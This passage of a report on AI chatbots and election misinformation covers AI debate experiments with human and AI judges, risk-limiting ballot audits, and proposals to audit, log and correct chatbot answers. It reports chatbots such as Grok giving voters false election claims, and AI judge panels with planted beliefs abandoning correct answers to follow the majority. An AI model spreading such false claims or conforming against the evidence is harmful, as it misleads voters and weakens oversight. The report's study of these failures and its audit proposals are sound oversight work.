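|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In both studies, debate helped judges but a single adviser did not. This is a concern because ordinary chatbots are single advisers. In Rahman and colleagues' study, when the adviser argued for the wrong answer, only 49.3% of judges who had started with the right answer kept it.

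The gains from debate are modest. After a debate, 30% of judges in the COVID-19 study were wrong, and judges in the larger study did only a little better than a coin toss. The COVID-19 judges had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing one adviser. Someone who always claimed 50% confidence would have scored 0.25. Sceptical judges, who most resemble an audience that already believes a count was rigged, improved by 7 points with debate and 5 points with one adviser, a difference that could be due to chance.

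Combining several judges worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped people's verdicts and weighted each vote by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. Judgments made with at least 85% confidence were right 75.0% of the time, but only 27.6% of judgments reached that level, so a reviewer who relied only on them would have to abstain on most claims.

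Replacing the human judges with AI would be faster, but the results are mixed. In Carro and colleagues' tests without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. Panels of copies of one model tended to follow the majority. In panels of three whose members had planted beliefs, outnumbered judges who started with the correct answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while outnumbered judges who started with the wrong answer switched to the correct one only 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models reversed this pattern. Agreement among three copies of one chatbot is therefore not a good reason to trust their verdict on a rumour.

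Neither experiment tested a claim whose answer was still unknown, and Rahman and colleagues avoided claims that depended heavily on the date. Debaters can only use evidence that already exists, and in the minute after the AP feed showed no new votes for Pratt, the side alleging a strange result had a genuine screenshot, while the update that explained the result had not arrived. A judge forced to pick a winner might well have chosen the wrong side, so a debate about an election needs to let the judge answer "undecided".

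Debate is also slow. Each session in the COVID-19 study took about 11 minutes, whereas Grok usually replies in one minute. Debate would suit an operator deciding whether to label a post with millions of views, but it would take too long to use for every voter's question.

### How officials settle a close count

Election officials have long had to satisfy people who do not trust them. One of their best tools is the risk-limiting audit, in which people examine a random sample of paper ballots and keep examining more until the evidence for the announced winner is strong enough. Colorado held the first statewide audit of this kind in 2017, according to The Fulcrum's *A Democracy Cannot Run on an AI Model*.

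The "risk" is the chance that an audit will confirm the announced outcome if that outcome is wrong. Colorado's statute, which FindLaw reproduces, calls an outcome incorrect if a full recount would produce a different one. The state set a limit of 3% on this risk in 2025, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Risk-limit Set for the 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025). This does not mean that there is a 3% chance that the announced winner lost. If 1 in 1,000 announced winners had really lost, such audits would wrongly confirm at most about 3 in 100,000 of all announced winners.

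One method, BRAVO, uses a sample to guarantee this. Suppose officials report that Ana beat Ben 60% to 40%. The auditors start with the number 1 and draw ballots at random. They multiply the number by 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2 for each vote for Ana and by 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for each vote for Ben. They stop when it reaches 1 ÷ 0.03, or about 33.

- After 100 ballots that split 60 to 40, the number is about 7.5, so they continue.
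- After 200 ballots that split 120 to 80, it is about 56, so they confirm Ana's win.

If the race was really a tie, each ballot is equally likely to multiply the number by 1.2 or 0.8. The average multiplier is 1, so the number doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 33 is at most about 1 in 33, or 3%. If Ben really won, the chance is even lower. If the sample never gives enough support, the auditors count every ballot by hand.

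Audits of close races need far more ballots. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) calculates how many ballots BRAVO would have needed in the 2016 presidential election for a 90% chance of finishing in one round. The number was 181 in Alabama, where the margin was about 29 percentage points, and 96,608 in Florida, where it was 1.2 points. Florida's margin was 23 times smaller, but its sample was more than 500 times larger because the number of ballots grows with the square of 1 ÷ margin. The paper's own method roughly halves both samples.

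Colorado uses a more efficient kind of audit that compares individual paper ballots with the machine's record of each one. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) explains that the sample needed for such audits grows in proportion to 1 ÷ margin, so halving the margin doubles the sample instead of quadrupling it.

The procedure limits how much anyone has to trust one person. The Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) describes a public meeting in 2025 where officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice to create the number that determines which ballots to check. Gigafact's *Are Colorado election audits run solely by Democrats?* (2026) explains that a Democrat and a Republican in each county then read the chosen ballots, and any discrepancies that could affect the margin lead to another round. But the secretary of state, an elected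 politician, sets the risk limit and chooses which contests the audit targets.

An audit is only as reliable as the paper ballots it checks. If someone destroyed 4,000 ballots before the sampling began, checking the remaining ones would not reveal it. To detect the loss, officials would need separate records of how many ballots they had sent out, received and stored.

A recount checks every ballot again, though the method matters. After one Colorado primary, counties tested their machines and rescanned the ballots, and only a handful of votes changed, according to Common Cause's *Colorado Primary Election Results Reaffirmed in Recount*. But someone who thinks the machines are rigged has little reason to accept a second scan. A hand count addresses that suspicion better, but it takes longer and people make mistakes too.

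Courts hear disputes that a recount cannot settle, such as whether a group of ballots was legal. Like an AI debate, a trial has two opposing sides, but a judge can also question witnesses under oath and order a county to hand over records. The judge must give reasons, which a higher court can review. Even so, many election cases end without an answer to the underlying claim. A judge who dismisses a lawsuit because it was filed too late has not decided whether the accusation was true, so a chatbot should not report the dismissal as a debunking.

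### Auditing a chatbot like a count

A similar audit could check a chatbot's answers about voting rules and certified totals. The operator would store its election answers, public dice would pick a sample, and reviewers from both parties would compare each one with the official record. If the true error rate were 2% or more, a random sample of 174 answers would contain no errors less than 3% of the time:

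0.98^174 ≈ 0.0297

If the reviewers found no errors in a sample of that size, they could therefore claim that the error rate is below 2%, with a risk limit of 3%. They would draw a larger sample if they found an error. The sample would come from answers that voters received, so the company could not object that outsiders had tested the wrong product.

Reviewers can't check a disputed claim the way they check a ballot, because a claim such as "the count was rigged" has no mark that two people can look at. While the truth about the count is unknown, they could still check whether the chatbot failed to say that the count was unfinished, linked to pages that didn't support its answer, or treated an accusation as a finding.

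Two reviewers from rival parties may disagree. Requiring them to agree would let either side block an accurate finding, as seems to have happened with Community Notes on the Pratt rumour. It would be better to publish both opinions along with the answer and its sources.

### The records an investigation needs

None of this works unless the operator keeps the evidence. Six things would have cleared up many of the uncertainties about the errors since 2024.

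| What to keep or provide | Question it could have answered | Closest thing that exists |
|---|---|---|
| The question and full answer, with the time | What did Starbuck ask ChatGPT about third-place candidates? | X publishes data on every Community Note, but private chats are visible only to the user and operator |
| The model version and instructions | Did an instruction cause Grok's claim that Trump won in 2020? | xAI publishes prompts, though the public copy has been out of date |
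| The sources retrieved | Did the draft note cause Grok's error about Boston? | Some answers show links |
| A public error log | How many people saw the false ballot deadlines? | Isolated explanations, such as Meta's in 2024 |
| An appeal to a person | Could an official have had the deadlines fixed sooner? | Complaint forms and letters to the company |
| A correction to everyone who saw the error | Did Grok's users learn that the Pratt claim was false? | Meta has notified people who shared posts that fact-checkers rated false |

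Existing law provides only part of this oversight. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users a right to appeal when a platform removes their posts, but not when a chatbot gives a false answer. The EU's AI Act provides for automatic logs in systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI intended to influence how people vote but probably not a general chatbot that happens to answer questions about an election. In the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant records, so a written complaint from an official may help preserve the evidence. This helps little when the false answer doesn't name anyone who could sue.

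The companies' plans for the 2026 midterms focused on giving better answers. OpenAI added live vote counts from the AP to ChatGPT, and *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) announced the same for Google's AI products. Neither plan mentions an error log or a way to tell people that an earlier answer was wrong. Both plans should include these, because even a good source can be briefly wrong. The incomplete update about Pratt came from an AP feed, and a chatbot connected to it could have repeated the zero to anyone who asked before the next update.

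A correction should appear where the person saw the mistake and name it plainly. It could read, "On 2 June we told you that Spencer Pratt received no votes in a new release. The data was incomplete. He received 21,870."

The main argument against keeping these records is privacy. A government looking for opponents would want a log of who asked whether an election was stolen, and a subpoena could force the operator to hand it over. But an operator needs to know which accounts received a false answer only until it has sent them a correction. It could store the link between account and answer separately, delete it once certification and any court challenges are over, and keep the question, answer and sources without the person's name. It would also have to remove personal details from the question itself, since people often tell a chatbot where they live when they ask where to vote.
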